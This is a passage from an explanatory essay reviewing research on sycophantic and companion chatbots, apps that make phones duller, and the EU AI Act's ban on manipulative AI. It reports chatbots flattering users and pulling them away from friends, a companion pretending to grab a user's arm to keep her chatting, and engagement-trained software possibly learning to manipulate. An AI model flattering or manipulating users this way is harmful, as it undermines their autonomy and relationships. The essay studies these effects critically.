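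If the sycophantic chatbot did lower satisfaction, it probably did so by comparison. People felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and this narrower gap statistically explained 41% of the difference in satisfaction. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make people put more blame on the other person in a conflict. So the chatbot may make friends seem worse without criticising them.

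It is less clear whether companions keep people from seeing their friends. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, then 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the study measured chatbot use and time with others in the same follow-up survey, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already alone. The estimated link between chatbot use and well-being through time with others was also tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of chatbot use.

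In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested for a causal effect by randomly assigning 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. A study of this size could miss a modest effect, and heavy users may react differently.

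The experiments show that a sycophantic assistant can make people less willing to repair a conflict and can compete with friends as a source of advice. The evidence that it makes friendships less satisfying is weaker. It is still conjecture that companion apps gradually spoil their users' relationships, or that training for engagement teaches software to do this.

### Making a phone duller on purpose

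People also use software to make their own phones less appealing. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave about 2,000 American adults an app that measured their phone use and let some of them set daily time limits for other apps. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. Over 12 weeks, people who could set limits spent about 22 minutes (16%) less per day on social media and similar apps, although nobody paid them to set any limits.

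Allcott and colleagues also paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use. This reduced their use by 56 minutes a day during the three weeks of payments and by 19 minutes a day in the three weeks afterwards. The lasting effect suggests that social media use is partly a habit. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

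A limit that can't be changed until the next day removes an option for the rest of the day. Some participants could override their limits after a wait, which made the option worse without removing it. Companies also use waits to stop people from leaving, but these participants chose the wait themselves and could cancel it for the next day.

Switching a phone to black and white is a purer example of making an option worse, because everything stays available but looks duller. In *True colors*, Holte and Ferraro (2020) found that students who did this cut their screen time by nearly 40 minutes a day. But unlike a time limit, a grey screen also spoils the photographs a person enjoys.

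Making an app harder to open may reduce people's desire to use it, as well as how much they use it. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied 280 users of *one sec*, which makes people wait and take a breath before a chosen app opens, then offers to close it. Users gave up on 36% of their attempts to open these apps. By the sixth week, they were trying to open them 37% less often than in the first. This suggests that users wanted the apps less, but the study had no comparison group, Riedel developed *one sec*, and people who install such a tool already want to cut down.

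### The European ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to that person or others.

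The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break it have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The corresponding passage in the 2021 draft, which Franklin and colleagues quote, covered only subliminal techniques used *in order to* distort behaviour. The final text also covers techniques that merely have this effect. This matters for software that has learned to manipulate people without its developers' intent, although the word "purposefully" leaves room for dispute about such cases.

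The requirement of significant harm narrows the ban considerably. An AI companion that pretends to grab a user's arm is clearly manipulative, but a regulator would find it hard to show that an extra minute of chatting significantly harmed her. The regulator would probably have to argue that many such minutes add up, or that the user was especially vulnerable, which a separate part of Article 5 addresses. A slight drop in her satisfaction with her friends would be even harder to prove.

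The ban's wording applies equally to making one option worse and making another better. It would allow an app that put Nora off wine at her request, since she would know what it was doing and want the result. But if an app secretly put her off wine and she became healthier and happier, it might not break the ban, because the ban applies only when there is harm. Someone who thinks the secret app would still wrong her would need a different law to prohibit it.
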